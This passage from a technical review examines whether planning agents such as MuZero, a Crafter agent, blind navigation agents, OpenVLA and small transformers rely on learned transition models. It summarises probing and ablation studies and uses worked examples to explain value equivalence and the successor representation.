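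MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, and is more likely to choose moves that the simulations visited more often. The program never checks that the robot would be on c1 after two moves. The search works as long as s² leads to the right predictions. MuZero gets the list of legal moves from the environment only for the current position, so further down the tree the search can consider illegal moves or continue after the game has ended.

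For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played, runs h on the first position, and applies g to the moves it actually made. It compares the predictions at each step with what happened, using the loss

lₜ(θ) = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²,

where k runs from 0 to 5. The three terms in brackets measure errors in the reward, value and policy. Their targets are the observed reward u, the return z (in board games, the final result), and the search's own distribution of visits π. The last term, with its own constant c, keeps the weights θ small.

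MuZero's training loss does not compare the model's hidden states with the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can instead "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". Trained this way, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, and beat R2D2, the leading model-free agent at the time, in 42 of 57 Atari games.

### Models that preserve only values

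The theory of what such a model must get right is called *value equivalence*. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, start from the Bellman operator, which looks one step ahead. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, it computes

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ],

the expected reward for the next action A plus the discounted number assigned to the next state S′. A model has its own operator, T̃_π, based on its own rewards and transitions. It is value equivalent to the environment, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if T̃_π v = T_π v for every policy and function in those sets. If the sets include all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies.

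*Proper value equivalence* is a weaker condition, requiring only that each policy in the set have the same value function in the model as in the environment, ṽ_π = v_π. Many different models can satisfy it, even when the set contains every policy.

For example, suppose a robot stands in a hallway with a door at each end. One door leads to a red room and the other to a blue room, and each has a charger. In the hallway, the robot can go left, go right or wait. Any action in either room earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The two worlds in the table differ only in which room is on the left.

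| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Room on the left | Red | Blue |
| Room on the right | Blue | Red |
| Value of either room | 1 | 1 |
| Value of the hallway if the robot always goes left | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Value of the hallway if the robot always goes right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Value of the hallway if the robot waits half the time | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Every policy has the same value in both worlds, so a perfect model of World 1 is also a proper value-equivalent model of World 2. Ordinary value equivalence can distinguish the two worlds, for example with the function that assigns 1 to the red room and 0 to everything else. For the policy that always goes left, applying the Bellman operator to this function gives the hallway a value of 0.9 in World 1 and 0 in World 2. But no policy has this function as its value function, so proper value equivalence doesn't require a model to match that result.

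The robot's model can ignore which door leads to which room as long as the rewards stay the same. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best policy in the environment. But if someone removed the charger from the blue room, a robot planning with this model might choose the wrong door. A model that recorded which door leads to which room would need only the new reward.

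The guarantee also fails if the model is wrong about even one deterministic policy, because that policy might be the best one. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, minimising MuZero's loss also minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. But MuZero trains only on games it has played, which cover a small share of the possible policies.

Theorists are still working out when this kind of training succeeds. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies it in control problems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, which are simple enough to allow proofs.

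### Accurate for familiar play

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how close trained MuZero models come to value equivalence. It used three environments with no randomness or hidden information: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), a deterministic version of Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on Breakout, and saved each network at several stages of training.

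The study measured a model's error by comparing the total discounted reward that a sequence of actions earns in the real game with the total the model predicts. Suppose three actions earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the model predicts 0, 0.1 and 0.6, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The real total is 0.81, the predicted total is about 0.58, and the error is about 0.23.

The researchers first tested the models on each agent's current policy. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon approached the number of steps the models were unrolled for in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The models are therefore not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour they predict best.

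He et al. then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. In all three games and throughout training, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

Some of those sequences include moves that no sensible player would make, so the researchers also tested each saved model on the policies the same agent followed at other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits planning, because a search is unlikely to find a better policy if the model's predictions don't rank it higher. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

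In the final experiments, the agents searched with either the learned model or the real game. To isolate the model's contribution, the researchers removed the value network's estimates and had the search play out random moves instead. They also compared searches guided by the learned policy with "free" searches that gave every move the same prior probability.

| Environment | Learned model, guided by the policy | Learned model, free search |
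|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Better than the policy alone, with enough simulations | Works to some extent, but far worse than with the real game |
| Lunar Lander | Better than the policy alone, with enough simulations | Fails |
| Breakout | No better than the policy alone | Fails |

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, the gains from guided search were still much smaller with the learned model than with the real game. Early in training on Cart Pole, the model made smaller errors on the action sequences that guided search explored than on those that free search explored.

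The selection rule explains why. In the worked simulation, "left" has a probability of 0.05 and a score of only 0.19, so the search will seldom use the model to predict where "left" leads. The policy learns from the agent's own searches, so the moves it gives high probability are mostly ones the agent has made before, which the model has also trained on. Guiding the search with the policy was meant to save time, but it also keeps the search where the model is reliable.

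The test is harsher than MuZero's ordinary planning, which normally stops at a new state and uses the value network. In Lunar Lander, the search could run up to 128 steps ahead with a model trained on ten. The failure of free search therefore shows that the model is a poor general simulator, but it doesn't show that MuZero's usual planning fails. In all three games, the complete agents did much better with planning than with the policy alone, though the value network may account for part of the difference.

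He and colleagues speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to compute values and policies, much as the extra ticks help a DRC, rather than by letting it find new policies through search.

### Recovering the environment from hidden states

Because He and colleagues measured only predicted rewards, their results don't show whether the hidden states also contain the position of the pole or the ball. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) looked at the hidden states directly. They trained an ordinary MuZero agent with hidden states of only four numbers on MountainCar, where a state consists of a car's position and velocity. They then ran the whole range of positions and velocities through the representation function and plotted the resulting hidden states in three dimensions.

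The hidden states formed a bent and stretched version of the true grid of positions and velocities, although no part of the loss required this. Neighboring states on the true grid were often far apart in the plot if the car needed many moves to get from one to the other. The agent had therefore learned something from rewards and reward-based targets about which states lead to which.

The plots also showed a mismatch between encoded and predicted states. The researchers took a successful run and encoded every state along it with h, which traced one path through the plot. They then encoded only the first state and applied g repeatedly with the same actions. The second path should have matched the first, but it ran through a completely different region. Repeated experiments gave the same result. De Vries and colleagues warn that this could make planning unstable, and *UniZero* (2024), which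 proposes a different design for the model, repeats the warning.

The dynamics function, g, may still track the car's position and velocity despite the mismatch. The loss only requires f to make correct predictions from both regions, so g could encode the same information differently from h. A probe trained on states from h might then fail on states from g even though they contain that information. Training a separate probe on states from g would show whether they do.

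In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) came closer to such a test. They added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game, and trained it together with MuZero on states from both h and g. They used 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. As in the original MuZero, they unrolled the model for five steps during training.

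In the two board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few imagined moves and were blurry by the 20th. Even when the researchers unrolled the model for a whole game, the decoded positions followed the general course of the real game, with some stones wrong. The decoded pictures from the Atari models were worse. Small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred or vanished, sometimes before any unrolling, and beyond five steps the pictures drifted from the real ones. In all five games, errors were generally larger for states from early in training, which the final agent no longer encountered.

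The researchers also decoded part of a search tree in Gomoku. The decoded boards were accurate after legal moves but blurry after illegal ones, such as placing a stone on an occupied point, and when play continued after someone had won. The value estimates often stayed correct anyway. In one line, White completed five in a row after Black had already done so, and the model still evaluated the position as a win for Black. On average, value estimates remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game, so the search could use them even where the decoded board was unreadable.

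These pictures may overstate how much detail the hidden states would otherwise hold, because training the decoder jointly with the model encourages them to store it. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong when the decoder's loss had a weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The agent's score showed no clear trend (384 at a weight of 1 and 359 at 25), so playing Breakout doesn't seem to require hidden states that a decoder can turn into accurate pictures. But a low weight also trains the decoder less, so bad pictures don't prove that the hidden states lacked the ball's position. In Go, the decoded boards were clear at every weight tested, apart from some misplaced stones at weights below 1. This may be because so much of a Go board affects who wins that predicting the winner already requires information about most of it.

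Guei and colleagues also examined how MuZero can play well even though its model gets less accurate the further ahead it predicts. The search averages many value estimates, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the true value is 0.55 and four estimates are 0.70, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.45, each is off by at least 0.10, but their average is exactly right. In Go, averages of 15 or 30 estimates had much smaller errors than single estimates. In Pong, averaging made little difference because the errors tended to go in the same direction. However, those errors stayed within a narrow range.

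The researchers also argue mathematically that the search still finds the best move in the long run if the average error shrinks to zero. This condition is demanding because the search selects moves with high estimates more often, so it tends to revisit positions that the model overestimates, and those errors don't cancel. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, which is consistent with this problem. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong.

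### How much of MuZero's skill comes from planning?

Flaws in MuZero's model matter less if the agent rarely depends on it. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues tested MuZero with search removed from different parts of the agent. They used eight tasks, including Sokoban, 9×9 Go, two Atari games and three simulated control problems. MuZero normally uses search to set the policy's training targets and to choose moves both during and after training. The table gives the median score across tasks, where 0 is a randomly initialised policy and 100 is the full agent.

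| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (training looks only one step ahead) | 46.7 |
| To set training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and to choose moves after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it gives the policy better moves to imitate and better games to learn from. After training, the policy can do nearly as well without search in most tasks. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a double pendulum, still gained much from it. The search during training didn't have to be deep. Even in Sokoban and Go, agents that searched only two steps ahead during training performed reasonably well.

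Hamrick and colleagues then gave trained agents more simulations than usual in every task except Go. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points below the normal agent's, possibly because model errors had accumulated. When the real game replaced the learned model, the score was still only about 2 points above the normal agent's. In Ms. Pacman the score more than doubled, but there the real game also gave the search information that players can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

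The researchers also tried a breadth-first search, which explores every move in turn and ignores the policy's probabilities. Performance collapsed even when the search used the real game, so errors in the learned model cannot explain it. The likely cause is the value network, which is unreliable for positions the agent seldom reaches in its own play. When He and colleagues took the value network out of the search, they found that the model is unreliable for unfamiliar play too. Following the policy protects the search from errors in both the model and the value network.

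It also limits how much planning can help in new situations, and handling those is one of the main reasons to want a model. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new mazes. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply after that. Searching with the real game instead helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained directly on the test mazes.

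Results in Go show that a learned model can support much longer planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, and its play kept improving when they allowed it up to ten seconds. It matched AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. In Atari, the gains from more search levelled off at around 100 simulations.

In five of the tasks, Hamrick and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing observations, which forced the model to represent more of the environment. Most agents began to learn sooner, but the contribution of planning hardly changed. This fits the theory of value equivalence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a model can reproduce observations accurately and still be poor for control if it misses details that affect the reward.

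### Is that enough for the bridge principle?

MuZero plans under every definition used so far, at least when its search is running. Whether it fits the co-occurrence claim depends on what the transition model has to represent.

If a world model must give the complete next state for every action, including those the agent rejects, MuZero's training doesn't guarantee one. The hallway example shows that a model can be perfect for planning and still leave out which room a door leads to, and He and colleagues found that trained models are least accurate for the actions the agent avoids. By this definition, MuZero is probably a counterexample in Breakout, though it comes closer to having a world model in Go.

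At the other extreme, one could count any function that takes a state and an action and returns another state as a world model. MuZero then fits the claim only because its designers included such a function, and it would fit even if g had learned nothing.

A more useful standard is that the model must correctly predict the consequences the planner compares for the actions it considers. MuZero roughly meets this standard in ordinary play, but an agent can fail it. When He and colleagues made the search consider unfamiliar moves, it worked poorly in Cart Pole and failed in Lunar Lander and Breakout. On this reading, the bridge principle requires a planner's model to cover the options it compares, which may be a small part of the environment.

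MuZero's search relies on g by construction, because it has no other source of information about where imagined moves lead. But this applies only to moves that MuZero chooses by search. The policy network doesn't use g when it plays alone, and in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks it played nearly as well alone as with search. Like Leela, this network learned to imitate a search, and it might or might not have learned to look ahead itself. None of these studies examined its activations for signs of look-ahead.

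MuZero's search can work with hidden states from which the full observation can't be recovered, so a network that learns to plan, such as the Sokoban agent, might use a transition model that doesn't include the complete next board. A probe for every square could then fail even though the network represents whether a push would leave a box stuck. Researchers should therefore also probe for the consequences that make one move better than another.

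## Do planning and world models come apart in other networks?

Neuropsychologists test whether two mental capacities are separate by looking for a *double dissociation*, in which each capacity appears without the other. For example, some patients with brain damage can repeat a telephone number they have just heard but can't form lasting memories, while others form lasting memories normally but can't hold more than a digit or two in mind. The first group alone doesn't show that short-term and long-term memory are separate, because forming lasting memories might be the harder task for a single system. But a single system doesn't easily explain both groups, because the harder task should fail first in everyone.

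A double dissociation between planning and transition models would require one network that has a transition model but doesn't plan, and another that plans without one. Only the second would refute the bridge principle. Both cases must also concern the same kind of world model, so Othello-GPT, which has a state representation, can't be paired with a planner that lacks a transition model.

Researchers could also test for a separation within one network by erasing its transition model. If its plans stayed just as good, the claim that planning relies on a world model would be false for that network. Most of the available evidence comes from comparing different networks, and those described as having "no planning" have often not been tested for it.

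### What a Crafter agent's value estimates depend on

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond. The player earns 1 point for the first completion of each of 22 achievements and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a model-free agent that learned the game over 10 billion steps in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. The agent's policy chooses actions, and a second output, the critic, estimates the value of the current state. Training uses these estimates to improve the policy.

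The researchers changed one part of the observation at a time and recorded how the critic's estimate changed. They took 3,483 states from just before the agent mined its first diamond and made four versions of each, with and without the diamond and with and without an iron pickaxe. A diamond is useful only to a player with an iron pickaxe, so the version with both should have the highest value. They ran similar tests for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and for a plant that the player can eat only when it is ripe. The last column shows how often ranking the versions at random would give the expected result.

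| Rule | States with the expected result | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe | 95.6% | 25% |
| Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe | 87.7% | 25% |
| Eating a plant requires it to be ripe | 99.3% | 50% |

These results rule out a critic that raises its estimate whenever a diamond is in view, but not one that has learned that a diamond and an iron pickaxe together tend to come shortly before a reward. Such a critic would need no information about what the world looks like after the player mines the diamond. Naderi and colleagues call what they found an implicit world model, but they measured only values, not predictions of the next state.

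The agent has no memory, and the critic also seems to use a cruder cue, the player's inventory, to estimate how many one-time rewards are left. The researchers swapped inventories between early and late observations from the same episode. The late inventory lowered the critic's value estimate for both observations in 89.1 per cent of 10,000 pairs. This cue can hide what the critic has learned about the rules. The player needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, yet the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone nearby if the player has that pickaxe. The critic may not have learned the rule, or the inventory cue may outweigh it.

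The study didn't test for planning, though some of the agent's behaviour looks like foresight. In 69 per cent of episodes it ended the game by walking into lava, nearly always when its food, water or energy was almost gone. Dying in lava carries no penalty, whereas a starving agent loses 0.1 points with each unit of health. But the training method reinforces whatever actions were followed by more reward, so the agent could have learned this habit without predicting that it would starve. Another agent trained with a 2-point penalty for dying didn't develop the habit.

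### Maps in agents that cannot see

Navigation agents provide better evidence of a world model. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could sense only their own movement to reach a given point in a simulated house. The agents had a general-purpose memory with no built-in map, and learned from rewards for getting closer to the goal. In houses they had never visited, they reached the goal 95.1 per cent of the time, and their paths were about 62.9 per cent as efficient as the shortest ones. A simple wall-following program reached the goal only 46 per cent of the time, even with a hint at each wall about which way to turn.

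To find out what the memory contained, the researchers let one agent walk from start to goal, copied its final memory into a second agent and sent that agent on the same trip. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0 per cent. Second agents that began with an empty memory were only about 13 points less efficient, so the copied memory explains only part of the improvement over the first agent. The memory was equally useful for the trip back from goal to start, which suggests it held more than a list of moves. The second agent also took shortcuts across floor that the first had never touched.

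The researchers then trained another network to draw a floor plan from the memory. The overlap between the drawn and true plans (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) averaged 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for plans drawn from an untrained agent's memory. Some drawings correctly included walls the agent had never reached.

A floor plan contains much of what a transition model of a house needs, because whether a step forward succeeds depends on what is in the way. However, the researchers trained both the second agent and the drawing network to read the first agent's memory. Like a successful probe, these results show that the information was available, not that the first agent used it to compare routes. The first agent did use its memory, since its success rate fell to almost zero without it, but it may have done so mainly to follow walls and avoid obstacles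 it had already hit.

The agents also show little sign of planning far ahead. A decoder could predict from an agent's memory where it would be ten steps later, but did no better than chance over longer periods. Wijmans and colleagues point out that agents often have to turn back, and that an agent that foresaw this would have taken a different path.

Navigation doesn't always produce a map. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of a map in agents with a depth camera, which lets them see nearby walls. A blind agent trained in a single house, with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest paths. It always succeeded in that house but never in a new one. The agent resembles the network with stored routes from the grid example, but nobody has shown that it compares its routes, so it isn't a counterexample to the co-occurrence claim.

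### What a robot model predicts about its own future

OpenVLA is a model with seven billion weights that controls a robot arm. It chooses movements based on a camera image and a written instruction, and it learned to do this by imitating demonstrations. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the model's activations contain information about how the scene will change.

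They represented the image at step t by a list of numbers, eₜ, and trained probes to predict the change K steps later, eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ. They used the change because the scene barely differs from one step to the next, so a probe could predict the future image itself by copying the present one. For one step ahead, the best probes explained 9 to 18 per cent of the variation in the change, depending on the set of tasks. For 30 steps ahead, they explained 52 to 67 per cent, perhaps because noise dominates the small changes between neighbouring steps. The probes did better with access to OpenVLA's activations than with the image representation alone, so the network had computed something useful for the prediction.

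But the probes never received a proposed action. They predicted what happens when OpenVLA carries on as usual, and the mathematical argument in the paper makes the same simplification. It treats the robot and its policy as a single system,

eₜ₊₁ = F(eₜ),

whereas a transition model has the form sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). If OpenVLA has learned that the arm usually ends up at the mug, a probe could predict the later scene even if the network had no information about what would happen if the arm turned away. Molinari and colleagues did not change any activations, so they also couldn't show whether OpenVLA uses these predictions to choose its movements.

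### The successor representation

An agent can use predictions of this kind to choose actions. The best-known example is the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state if it takes a certain action now and then follows its present policy, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, a, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, then policy π ].

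The sum starts at t = 0, and the indicator 1(…) equals 1 when the agent is in state s′ and 0 otherwise. If r(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · r(s′),

with the sum running over all states s′.

The robot grid from the first section shows how this works.

```
3    .   .   .
2    .   #   C
1    R   .   .
     a   b   c
```

Suppose the robot has learned to take the bottom route from a1 and the top route from a2, and that γ = 0.9. Its successor representation for a1 then contains these entries.

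| First move | b1 | c1 | a2 | a3 | b3 | c3 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

With the charger on c2, going right is worth 0.81 and going up is worth 0.66, so the robot correctly goes right. If someone tells the robot that the charger has moved to b3, the same table gives 0 for right and 0.81 for up, so the robot changes direction without any practice. A robot that had stored only the values of its actions would still go right.

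Now suppose the charger is back on c2 and someone puts an invisible wall on c1. The robot starts one trip on b1, tries to go right and finds that it can't, so it updates its predictions for b1. The researcher then returns it to a1. The robot hasn't travelled from a1 since the change, so its entries for a1 still predict that going right leads to the charger, and it heads into the dead end. A robot with a transition model would change only its entry for moving right from b1. When it searched from a1, it would find the bottom route closed and go up.

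| What the robot stores | First move after the charger moves | First move after the route closes |
|---|---|---|
| Values of actions | Right (wrong) | Right (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Up (correct) | Right (wrong) |
| Transition model, used for search | Up (correct) | Up (correct) |

A fair test requires two conditions. The robot must not practise from a1 after finding the wall, in reality or by replaying old trips in memory, because practice would eventually correct the successor representation too. It also must not see the wall, because a network that receives a picture of every new layout could learn to compute fresh predictions for each one. For instance, the Sokoban agent's plans changed when Bush and colleagues added walls, but the new walls were visible in the picture. Testing such networks would require the edit described in the first section, which closes the route inside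 the network but not in the picture.

The successor representation is a borderline case of a transition model. With γ = 0, it predicts only the next state and is a transition model. With γ = 0.9, it mixes the effects of an action with those of the policy that follows, but a researcher can still separate them. The entries for b1, where the robot goes right, are 1 for c1 and 0.90 for c2. Subtracting 0.9 times these from the entries for going right from a1 leaves 1 for b1 and 0 everywhere else, which is the transition from a1 to b1. As with the agents that Richens and colleagues describe, the agent may not use the model that a researcher can recover.

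It is also a borderline case of planning, because the robot compares actions by their predicted consequences but never forms a sequence of actions. The OpenVLA results would fit a network that had learned something like a successor representation. Researchers could look for a transition model by probing OpenVLA for the results of movements it would not choose.

### Finding a path through a tree in the prompt

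A network that receives a full description of its environment could plan without having learned any facts about it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a small transformer of this kind. Each prompt lists the branches of a new 16-node tree, then gives a goal and the root, and the network has to output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, a small fraction of those possible, it found the whole path in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

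The tree below is a smaller example.

```
        1
       / \
      2   3
     / \   \
    4   5   6
             \
              7
```

If the goal is 7, the network must go from 1 to 3 rather than 2, and it can work this out only from branches further down, which it traces backwards from the goal. Its first layer copies each parent's label to its child's position in the prompt, so the activations for 7 also record that its parent is 6. The second layer finds the branch that ends at 7 and copies 6 to the end of the prompt. The third layer then finds the branch that ends at 6 and copies 3. Since 3 is directly below the root, the network outputs it as the next step. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that working backwards avoids guesswork because each node has only one parent but can have several children.

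Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping activations between trees. If the attention in the third layer carries only the node two steps above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that position should work equally well. They made such swaps in each layer, and the network kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five steps. It can climb at most five steps this way because it has six layers and uses the first to record the branches.

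For longer paths, the network traces several pieces of the tree at once, stores them at positions in the prompt that it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins them. Replacing the stored pieces had no effect on paths of up to four steps but a large effect on paths of more than five. As a fallback, the network favours children that have children of their own, which makes sense because a node without children is a dead end unless it is the goal.

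The network clearly looks ahead, because nodes it will reach later determine its present choice. It is less clear whether it plans, because only one path leads to the goal. The network can find that path without comparing alternatives, and the experiments don't show that it evaluates whole routes by their consequences.

The network encodes transitions, including ones it won't use. A linear probe could perfectly decode both ends of a branch from the activations after the first layer, whether or not the branch was on the path. But this information is copied from the prompt, so it would not count as a learned world model under Li and colleagues' definition. The network has learned how to follow branches in any tree, rather than facts about a particular tree.

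If this is planning, the network therefore plans with a transition model that it was given rather than one it learned. This fits the co-occurrence claim, since the information is inside the network while it plans. The swapping experiments support the reliance claim, since the network finds its path by following the recorded branches. The case refutes the stronger claim that a planner must have *learned* its environment's transitions in training. These conclusions come from prompts that list the branches from the bottom of the tree upwards, the only order the researchers analysed in detail.

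### Language models that don't act on what they write or represent

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, collected 9,696 written reasoning traces from 14 language models playing four-in-a-row. A rule that uses only the position immediately after each candidate move predicted the models' choices better than one that also uses the deeper lines of play they wrote down.

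The researchers then deleted parts of the traces of three models and asked each model to choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move, along with the final decision, changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of cases. When they restored only the text about the move and its immediate consequences, the figure fell below 5 per cent. Also restoring the deeper lines lowered it by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The written search therefore affects the choice, but mainly through its shallowest part. The deeper lines may still matter while the model is writing the trace, and the shallow text may already contain their conclusions.

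In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three language models to rank the available actions by value. In a grid task, the probe found the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of states. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in less than 2 per cent. This resembles the way Leela's later layers override correct solutions. But the researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may combine information that the model never combines itself. Pushing activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the models' choices.

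Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, found a similar gap in small language models they trained to play tic-tac-toe. Probes perfectly distinguished boards that can't arise in a legal game from legal ones, yet the models played as usual on the impossible boards. The models may still have used a world model, since their task was to choose a move, not to report impossible boards.

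These studies bear only indirectly on the reliance claim, which concerns the information a network uses when it plans. A model that ignores its deeper lines may not be planning with them at all. How a network computed its values can't be inferred from the values themselves, and a network can recognise an impossible board without predicting what a move would do. Using written text as evidence has a further problem, because a model could describe the board wrongly and still choose the right move using an accurate internal board.
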